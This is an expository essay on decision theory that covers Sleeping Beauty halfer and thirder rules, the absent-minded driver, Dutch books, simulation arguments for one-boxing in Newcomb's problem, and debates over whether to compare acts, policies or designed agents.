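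Philosophers still disagree about which rule is correct. Lewis thought that Beauty should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 if she learned after waking that it was Monday, whereas Briggs's Halfer Rule keeps it at 1/2, a view known as double halfing. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues against Lewis's version by supposing that Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she is 50% confident of heads, but being woken is evidence for tails, so her confidence should then fall.

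### Why the two theories need different rules

An evidential driver who follows the Halfer Rule chooses the best plan. This driver weights each trip by its ordinary probability and expects to make the same choice at both junctions, so they again maximise 4c − 3c². The evidential thirder counts the second junction twice, once by expecting to make the same choice there and once by giving extra weight to trips that reach it.

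A causal driver considers one junction at a time and so needs the extra weight. If the driver raises c slightly, the value of the plan from the bar changes at the rate 4 − 6c. A causal driver can get the same figure by adding up what continuing gains over exiting at each junction, weighted by how often a trip reaches it:

1 × (4 − 3c) + c × (1 − 4) = 4 − 6c

Thirding divides these weights by 1 + c so that they add up to 1. This doesn't change which act has the higher value. At the best plan the total is zero, so a causal thirder has no reason to deviate. A causal halfer is too confident of being at the first junction and values continuing at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, so deviates from the plan.

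The table gives the probability of continuing at which each kind of driver settles, and what it is worth from the bar:

| | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.67, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| Evidential | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 0.67, worth 1.33 |

Briggs finds the same pattern in bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent will accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes, and adds a few cents to make each one attractive:

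| | First set, heads | First set, tails | Second set, heads | Second set, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −$15 | +$15 | +$15 | −$15 |
| Each waking | +$10 | −$10 | −$20 | +$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

The first set of bets, from Christopher Hitchcock, guarantees a loss for a causal halfer, who treats the waking bet as an even chance of winning or losing $10. An evidential halfer refuses that bet, because accepting it now means accepting it twice if the coin landed tails. The second set, Briggs's own, guarantees a loss for an evidential thirder, who sees a one-third chance of losing $20 and a two-thirds chance of winning $5 twice.

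Briggs also proves that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from all Dutch books, given three assumptions. These are that agents are certain they will bet the same way at moments they can't tell apart, that accepting a bet is no evidence about what the bet is on, and that a bet has no effects besides its payoff. The second assumption rules out the kind of correlation that makes Newcomb's problem difficult, so extending the result to problems with predictors would take more work.

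Even without predictors, evidential halfers have trouble with irrelevant details. In an example from Michael Titelbaum, a friend decides at random whether Beauty will see red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. She is certain to see red at some point if the coin landed tails, but has only a 50% chance of seeing it if the coin landed heads. The same is true of blue, so under the Halfer Rule, seeing either color lowers her credence in heads to 1/3.

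If she also thinks she would bet the same way whichever colour she saw, she is in the evidential thirder's position, and the second set of bets costs her $5. Vincent Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) argues that evidential agents are vulnerable in such cases whichever rule they follow. They could escape by not treating a choice in one situation as evidence about choices in situations that look different. Conitzer finds this unappealing, because one can add to the story a brain examination showing that colour doesn't influence how she decides.

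It is also unclear how much betting results can establish about belief. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz denies that vulnerability to a Dutch book makes a halfer irrational. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer shows that causal thirders maximise their expected winnings in a class of games where causal halfers sometimes do not, but allows that this may not settle what Beauty should believe.

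### The general results

The driver's problem is a game of imperfect recall, in which a player forgets something they knew earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in every such game with one player, the best plan is stable for a causal thirder, meaning that the agent never prefers a different act, given that it will follow the plan everywhere else. Jessica Taylor reached the same conclusion in 2016 for memoryless agents, which respond only to what they currently observe.

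Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer later showed that a policy is stable for a causal thirder exactly when no small shift of probability towards any act would raise the policy's expected value, as calculated before the game begins. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, add that the best policy is also stable for an evidential double halfer. That agent must assume that a new choice carries over to every moment it can't distinguish from this one, but not to situations that look different. Conitzer found this assumption unappealing.

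### The simulation argument for one-boxing

These results can apply to Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by simulating the agent. An agent facing the boxes then can't be sure whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice determines whether the predictor fills the opaque box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, attribute versions of this argument to several writers, including Taylor and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

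If the agent is 50% confident of being the simulation, one-boxing is better under CDT by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This agent thinks it influences either the prediction or the real choice, but doesn't know which. Any credence above about 0.1% that it influences the prediction is enough to favour one-boxing. An agent using functional decision theory, by contrast, thinks it influences both at once.

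The argument also works for less accurate predictors. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent if it lands tails, and fills the box at random if it lands heads. The box is then full 75% of the time for one-boxers and 25% of the time for two-boxers. A thirder has a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation, so one-boxing is better by about $332,667 per choice. The agent makes 1.5 choices on average, counting any simulated choice, so the total advantage is $499,000, which equals the expected gap between the two policies before the game begins. A halfer's credence is 1/4, which also favours one-boxing.

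By similar reasoning, a causal agent would pay in counterfactual mugging, since it might be a simulation that Omega runs after the coin lands heads, and would still refuse to pay in XOR blackmail. Both decisions would match prior-policy choice.

A simulation has a reason to one-box only if it cares about the real agent's money and not just its own experiences. The argument also changes the problem, because an agent that may be a simulation can't rule out that its act affects what is in the boxes. Two-boxers can therefore accept the argument and still recommend taking both boxes whenever the agent knows that it is real.

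### Predictors that do not run simulations

A predictor may scan brains without ever simulating anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, because anything certain to match the agent's behaviour has an equal claim to count as a copy. Many causal theorists will reject this, since a record of a scan doesn't deliberate.

The paper's formal results show how far such reasoning can go. They cover any problem in which other parts of the world, called dependants, behave in a way that varies with the agent's policy. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who must choose twice with no memory in between and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

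F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. With six simulations and one real Dorothea, a thirder has a credence of 6/7 that she is simulated. Given these beliefs, the best policy is stable for a causal agent.

An exact model of this kind exists only when the dependence is a suitable polynomial. If the dependence is only continuous, increasingly accurate simulation models have stable policies that approach the best one. If it is also differentiable, the agent can use "generalised generalised thirding", which weights each dependant according to how strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's policy. The best policy is again stable, provided the dependants randomise independently each time they act.

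None of this extends to every problem, because a dependence can be discontinuous, as when a predictor treats someone who is certain to one-box quite differently from someone who is 99.9% likely to. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, the only best policy is not stable under any reasonable theory of self-locating belief. A reasonable theory here must allow that the agent might be any exact copy of itself that could exist, and must give no credence to situations that have no chance of arising.

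Even where the method works, the credences seem chosen to fit the policy. Infinitely many sets of weights give the same stable policies for the same problem, so the weights don't look like ordinary estimates of where the agent is. They also support the policy that is best by evidential standards. The method can supply beliefs that favour one-boxing even when, as in Meacham's example, the prediction was made too early for any plan of the agent's to influence it. One could also treat the smoking lesion as a dependant and find beliefs on which a causal agent gives up smoking, a result few causal theorists would want.

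### Stable policies that are not the best

The results show that the best policy is stable, but other policies can be stable too. Suppose the driver's payoffs are 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. Always continuing is best. But a driver who is certain to exit at every junction knows that this is the first. Exiting is worth 1, while continuing would lead to the second junction, where the driver expects to exit and get 0. A causal thirder who plans to exit will therefore stick to that plan.

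Continuing with probability 1/4 is also stable, because both acts are then worth 0.8, but it is the worst plan. Dorothea's worst policy, cooperating 36% of the time, is stable too, with an expected payoff of 1.68. Her other stable policies are cooperating 88% of the time, for about 2.19, and never cooperating, for 2.08.

An evidential halfer avoids this trap in the driver's case, because changing the choice at one junction means changing it at both. But if the two junctions looked different, and the agent treated its choices at them as unrelated, it could get stuck in the same way. To be sure of finding the best policy, an agent has to compare whole policies. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best plan is NP-hard even for some games with a single repeated situation, so an efficient general method would also solve many other problems that have no known efficient solution. It is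 easier to look for a stable plan by gradual improvement. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) and Lambert, Marple and Shoham's *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018) show that stable plans always exist, even with several players.

The bomb case also has more than one stable policy. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the person looking at a bomb in the left-hand box. Someone whose policy is to take Left will almost never see a real bomb, so if they see one, they should be almost certain that they are the simulation, and taking Left makes sense. Someone whose policy is to take Right will see a real bomb nearly every time, so they should be only about 50% confident that they are the simulation. For them, taking Left means accepting about a 50% chance of dying to save a small fee. The simulation argument therefore gives a causal reason to take Left only to someone who already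 expects to take it.

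## What it means for one decision theory to do better than another

In the bomb case, taking Left is the policy with the highest expected value before the prediction, but taking Right is the best act for someone who can already see the bomb. Comparisons between whole theories are ambiguous in the same way. People who say that one theory does better may mean that it picks the better act in a given situation, or that it is the better procedure to follow through life. They may also mean that a population, or a machine being designed, would do better by using it.

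The forum post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight ways to make the comparison precise, and CDT and EDT each do better on at least one. One way is to suppose that a miracle overrides an agent's physical makeup at the moment of choice. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor could not have foreseen the miracle, so two-boxing would pay $1,000 more and CDT does better. Another way is to compare how rich agents actually end up. Those who choose as EDT recommends then do better, almost by definition. Other versions place the miracle at the agent's creation, or compare programmers by how successful their agents are.

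The post concludes that there is probably no fact about which theory is right, and compares the dispute to a debate about the best programming language. That conclusion seems hasty. People should say which comparison they mean, but someone facing two boxes still has to decide how many to take, and a causal theorist will say that only the first comparison bears on that decision.

### Setting everyone to the same theory

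Sjölander complains that decision theorists often say a theory gets a case right without saying what they are measuring. The proposed measure takes the viewpoint of a policymaker who could get everyone to follow the same theory, perhaps through education. The score of a theory d is

E(U(d))

which is the average utility people would have if someone set everyone's decision theory to d.

To define this exactly, Sjölander uses a structural equation model, a standard statistical tool for studying causes. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and an error term, which represents all other influences on it. The error terms are independent of one another. An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms, so the distribution of those terms describes the population. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value.

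In the smoking lesion case, the main variables and their direct causes are:

| Variable | Direct causes, besides an error term |
|---|---|
| Lesion | None |
| Decision theory, D | None |
| The agent's beliefs, M | D |
| Smoking, A | D, M and the lesion |
| Cancer | The lesion, and possibly smoking |
| Utility, U | Smoking and cancer |

An agent whose D is EDT picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), according to its beliefs M. An agent whose D is CDT picks the act a with the highest E(U(a)), where U(a) is the utility that would result if someone set the act to a.

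Sjölander then assumes that agents have correct beliefs about whatever quantities their own theory uses, and that a theory influences utility only through the act it leads to. The second assumption would be false if, for example, following CDT made people unhappily introspective.

Under these assumptions, CDT scores at least as well as EDT. The followers of a given theory all have the same correct figures, so they all choose the same act. If that act is a, the theory scores E(U(a)). CDT picks the act for which this is highest, so no theory that gives everyone the same act can score higher. With the earlier figures for the lesion, CDT followers would average −19 and EDT followers −20.

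The proof is sound, but its result depends mostly on the assumptions. Once a theory matters only through the act, the score is the quantity that CDT tells people to maximise. An evidential theorist could also object to how the model represents EDT. Sjölander points out that D and M completely determine what followers of either theory do, and in this model the lesion influences neither D nor M. The lesion can therefore affect smoking only among people who follow some other theory or none. A follower of EDT who abstains because smokers tend to have the lesion is relying on statistics about those other people. If she also took into account that she follows EDT, her act would carry no information about her lesion and she could smoke, which is the tickle defence with her decision theory in place of the urge.

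Sjölander also proposes "personal decision theory", in which agents choose the act that they expect to give them the most utility, instead of the act with the highest average utility in the population. It scores at least as well as every other theory under the same assumptions, but agents must know exactly how each act would turn out for them.

### The threshold in Newcomb's problem

The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem. The predictor may look at things that a person's decision theory influences, such as eye movements or neural activity, so Sjölander adds an arrow from the theory to the prediction. If x is the small prize and z the large one, a theory's score is

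E(U(d)) = x × P(agent two-boxes under d) + z × P(predictor expects one-boxing under d)

CDT leads everyone to take both boxes. EDT leads everyone to take one, provided that acts and predictions are correlated strongly enough in the existing population. Let Δ be the increase in the chance of a two-boxing prediction when people follow CDT instead of EDT. CDT has the higher score only if

Δ < x / z

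With the usual prizes, x / z is 0.001. If 1,000 people switch from EDT to CDT, they gain $1,000 each by taking the second box, or $1,000,000 in total, which one extra empty box would cancel.

Δ depends on how the predictor makes its predictions, not just on how accurate they are. If the predictor can tell with 99% accuracy which theory someone follows, Δ is 0.98 and followers of EDT are $979,000 better off on average. But suppose the predictor bases its predictions on nationality, as in MacAskill's example of the Scots and the English. Teaching people a new theory doesn't change their nationality, so Δ is zero and followers of CDT are $1,000 better off, however accurate the predictor was before the teaching.

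A theory that randomises can beat both. Suppose the predictor knows each person's probability of two-boxing and predicts whichever act is more likely. People who follow a theory that has them two-box 49% of the time will always find the box full, and will average $1,000,490. More generally, Sjölander shows that raising the probability of two-boxing raises the score as long as the probability of a two-boxing prediction rises by less than x / z times as much.

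This measure favours the policy level. It intervenes on the agent's decision theory, which comes before both the prediction and the act, and policy-CDT intervenes at the same point. In the standard cases, both also favour smoking despite the lesion and taking one box if the predictor can read how the agent makes decisions. Sjölander assumes that theories recommending the same act lead to the same predictions, so any theory that always one-boxes gets the same score as EDT in Newcomb's problem. EDT's high score there is therefore not an argument for conditioning.

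Someone who judges acts can accept all of these results and still take both boxes, because it is too late to change which theory the predictor saw. Neal builds this reading into the problem by stipulating that players care only about their winnings in a single game and have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Neal considers this delay crucial, because earlier thinking could influence the prediction.

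The best policy for a population can also differ from the best policy for one agent. In the prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, each program would get $1,000,000 if a policymaker set both to EDT, but only $1,000 if both were set to CDT. Policy-CDT, which sets only one program's policy, still recommends keeping the $1,000. Sjölander models only agents who act independently and leaves interactions between them for later work.

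### Testing theories like medicines

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares decision theorists to researchers who test drugs. An experiment varies one thing, the independent variable, and measures its effect on another. In decision theory the experiments are imaginary, and their results follow from the description of the problem. Greene thinks that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because they have different experiments in mind:

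| What the experiment compares | Newcomb, opaque box | Newcomb, million in plain view | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, with the prediction or lesion held fixed | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Average results of people who choose each act | One box | Both boxes | Abstain, unless the tickle defence works |
| Decision theories, adopted before any prediction | One box | One box | Smoke |

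The experiment in the middle row measures a correlation. The other two measure causal effects, as did the randomised experiments that separated act-CDT from policy-CDT. A causal theorist can therefore support one-boxing without adopting EDT. Greene calls theories that do well in such tests "success-first" theories. These theories recommend smoking because neither Susan, the smoker in the example, nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion.

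A decision problem usually specifies the agent's beliefs, which may be false. Greene therefore asks how agents would do on average if the real chances matched their beliefs. Greene also assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power and that their rewards don't depend directly on which theory they follow. If a demon killed followers of CDT, that wouldn't count against CDT, just as the deaths of poisoned patients wouldn't count against the flu drug they were taking. Newcomb's problem meets the condition on rewards because the predictor rewards agents it expects to one-box, whatever their reasoning. For the same reason, Greene denies that the predictor rewards agents for being irrational.

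In a variant of Death in Damascus that Greene takes from Ahmed, the traveller can pay $1 to choose a city by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. About half of the travellers who pay survive, while nearly all who don't pay die. An experiment on theories therefore supports paying. The result of an experiment on acts is less clear, because going to Aleppo after the toss seems to have the same effects as going there without a toss, apart from the lost dollar.

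No experiment can show whether we should test acts or theories. Greene argues for testing theories because it would be odd for rationality to hold people back compared with others who have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. An act-causalist can repeat Lewis's reply that one-boxers and two-boxers don't have the same opportunities. Greene would say that act-causalists should accept that rational people sometimes end up worse off.

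It is also hard to find a theory that passes all of these tests. Greene considers three earlier proposals:

- David Gauthier suggested performing the act that belonged to the best plan at some earlier time. This leaves open which time to use, and after the prediction the best plan is to take both boxes.
- Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" keeps resolutions that it has actually made. This is no help to someone who first hears about the game after the prediction.
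- Meacham's cohesive decision theory needs no actual resolution. But in its causal version, the advice depends on how likely an agent with no evidence at all would think it that the prediction is still to come. If that probability is below about 0.001, and the predictor is nearly perfect, the theory recommends two-boxing.

Greene finds none of them fully satisfactory and suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment. If the prediction came before the agent was born, for example, the agent's theory can't have influenced it. Greene thinks an experiment that made one-boxers richer in such a case would be testing whatever produced the agent.

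### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses chess to distinguish two kinds of standard. Checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will probably lose, and would do better to follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. In ethics, a *criterion of rightness* says what makes an act right, and a *decision procedure* is a method for deciding what to do. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and also that people will do more good by following the rule "almost never lie" than by trying to calculate the effects of every lie.

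MacAskill treats CDT and EDT as criteria for whether an act is right. Defenders of functional decision theory mostly argue that agents who use it get the most utility, which is a claim about decision procedures. MacAskill therefore says that functional decision theory isn't a rival to CDT and EDT.

The remark is only partly right, because one can turn a claim about procedures into a criterion by adding that an act is right if the best procedure would produce it. MacAskill recognises that this would be an indirect account of rightness, like the moral theory that acts are right if they follow the best rules. Such an account does compete with CDT, because the two disagree about whether someone who sees a full box should leave the $1,000 behind.

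MacAskill's main objection to functional decision theory is that it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who knows what state the world is in and the exact payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. In the bomb case, this means paying the fee and staying alive.

Abram Demski, replying in the comments, argues that one should judge a policy by its expected value under the prior probabilities that define the problem. He thinks the description of a problem must also explain how agents come to be in it. In the bomb case, that means counting everyone who saved the fee because the predictor correctly expected them to take Left.

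MacAskill objected to using the prior by imagining someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tasted both kinds and preferred hummus. Choosing by the prior seems to mean taking avocado, which is plainly wrong. Demski answers that the best policy under the prior is to take whichever sandwich one turns out to like. This answer works because what someone would do after preferring avocado has no bearing on what they get after preferring hummus, so planning from the prior gives the usual advice. The real disagreement is about cases like the bomb case, where planning from the prior gives strange advice because what someone would do on seeing a bomb affects how likely they are to see one.

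MacAskill adds that the best procedure depends on the world the agent lives in. For example, nobody should want their child to adopt functional decision theory in a world where people burn its followers at the stake. Greene's tests exclude that example, but MacAskill's other point still applies: no human brain could carry out the calculations of any of these theories from moment to moment, so the best procedure for a real person is a collection of rough rules. Greene allows for separate tests in which agents have limited time and ability, and those might well favour rough rules too.

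MacAskill suggests applying CDT to everything one can evaluate, including acts, characters and rules, rather than adopting a new theory. He calls this Global CDT. It can imply that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act but that being a cooperative person is best, for instance because others can recognize cooperative people and treat them better.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* objects that this doesn't capture every case where people would want to have committed themselves. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging the coin was always certain to land tails. No disposition could then have won the agent the $10,000, so once it knows the result, Global CDT gives it no reason to pay. The post proposes separating decision theory, which says which choices are rational, from "commitment theory", which studies how people should bind their future selves. Someone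 who had committed to paying Omega would pay, but on this view they wouldn't have to call the payment rational.

### When CDT recommends giving up CDT

An agent that follows CDT can also ask whether to keep following it. Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that CDT recommends giving up two-boxing for future predictions but not for past ones. If the agent can take a pill today that changes how it will choose, CDT therefore recommends switching to a rule of taking one box if the scan came after the pill and both boxes if it came before.

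By the same reasoning, the agent should make itself cooperate with copies made of it after the change, but keep defecting against copies that already exist.

Critics find this new rule ugly. It depends on when the agent changed itself, and it lacks the feature that made CDT attractive, which is never recommending an act that is certain to make things worse. After a scan made later than the pill, the agent will turn down $1,000 even though taking it would do no harm. A causal theorist can reply that the date matters because the pill can't influence earlier scans, and that the agent accepted losing the $1,000 when it took the pill.

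Philosophers call a theory *self-effacing* if it sometimes tells people not to follow it. A critic who uses this as an argument against CDT must also assume that a correct criterion of rightness would never be self-effacing. Many philosophers reject this assumption in ethics. They don't think utilitarianism must be false just because people might do more good by not thinking like utilitarians.

A causal theorist can also appeal to the competing principle that it is irrational to do something that will definitely make things worse. No criterion can satisfy both principles in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Before the prediction, an agent does best to become someone who will take only the full box. After seeing the million, that person makes things worse by leaving the $1,000 behind. A criterion that counts this act as rational violates the causal theorist's principle, and one that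 counts it as irrational is self-effacing.

Causal theorists tend to find the principle about acts much more convincing. But part of its appeal may come from a similar claim about people, that a *rational person* would never knowingly make things worse. This claim sounds just as obvious at first, but CDT recommends becoming a person who sometimes knowingly makes things worse. The intuition may therefore support CDT less than it seems to.

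The self-effacement objection does little to help EDT, though, because act-EDT is self-effacing too. Before the prediction is made, an act-EDT agent who expects to play the transparent game would also want to become a one-boxer. Before any letter about termites arrives, it would want to become someone who refuses to pay. If being self-effacing refutes CDT, it refutes act-EDT as well. The objection favours theories that choose policies from the prior, but those theories imply that an agent should take the box with the bomb.

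### Which algorithm to build

Researchers who study artificial agents often ask which decision algorithm would get the best results if built. A designer who expects a machine to face Newcomb's problem chooses its algorithm before any predictor examines the machine. According to CDT, EDT and functional decision theory, the designer should therefore build a machine that takes one box, even when the boxes are transparent.

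They also agree that a designer building two identical programs to play the copy version of the prisoner's dilemma should make them cooperate. The designer influences both programs, and each will end up with $1,000,000 if they both cooperate. But if one of the programs is already running and can rewrite only itself, then under CDT it should keep defecting, because rewriting itself won't change the other program.

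This agreement between the theories doesn't settle which acts are rational. Two people could write the same one-boxing program and still disagree about whether it acts rationally when it leaves $1,000 behind. One may see the loss as something a good design requires, and the other may see leaving the money as the correct choice.

Defenders of functional decision theory find this separation artificial. They think the rules of good choice should be the same for a person and a machine, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator. They also argue that people design their future selves whenever they try to change their habits. On their view, a standard of rationality that nobody should follow or build into anything has little value. A causal theorist can agree that the same standard applies to people and machines, and that changing a habit is an act with effects.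 But once the boxes are full, neither a person nor a machine can redesign the agent that the predictor examined.

The defenders' simplest argument is that their theory gets more utility. They sometimes specify actual average winnings, since the theories disagree about how to calculate expected winnings. But there is more than one such average. With the predictor who went by nationality, people disposed to one-box were much richer on average than people disposed to two-box, but they would have been slightly poorer if a lottery had assigned the dispositions. Which disposition gets more therefore depends on whether we count correlations or only effects.

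Designers can face the same choice themselves. Suppose two designers, working separately, each write a program for the prisoner's dilemma, and each is 80% confident that the other will make the same decision. A designer who follows EDT will write a program that cooperates, because this is good evidence that the other program will cooperate too. A designer who follows CDT will write one that defects, because the code they write can't change what the other designer writes.
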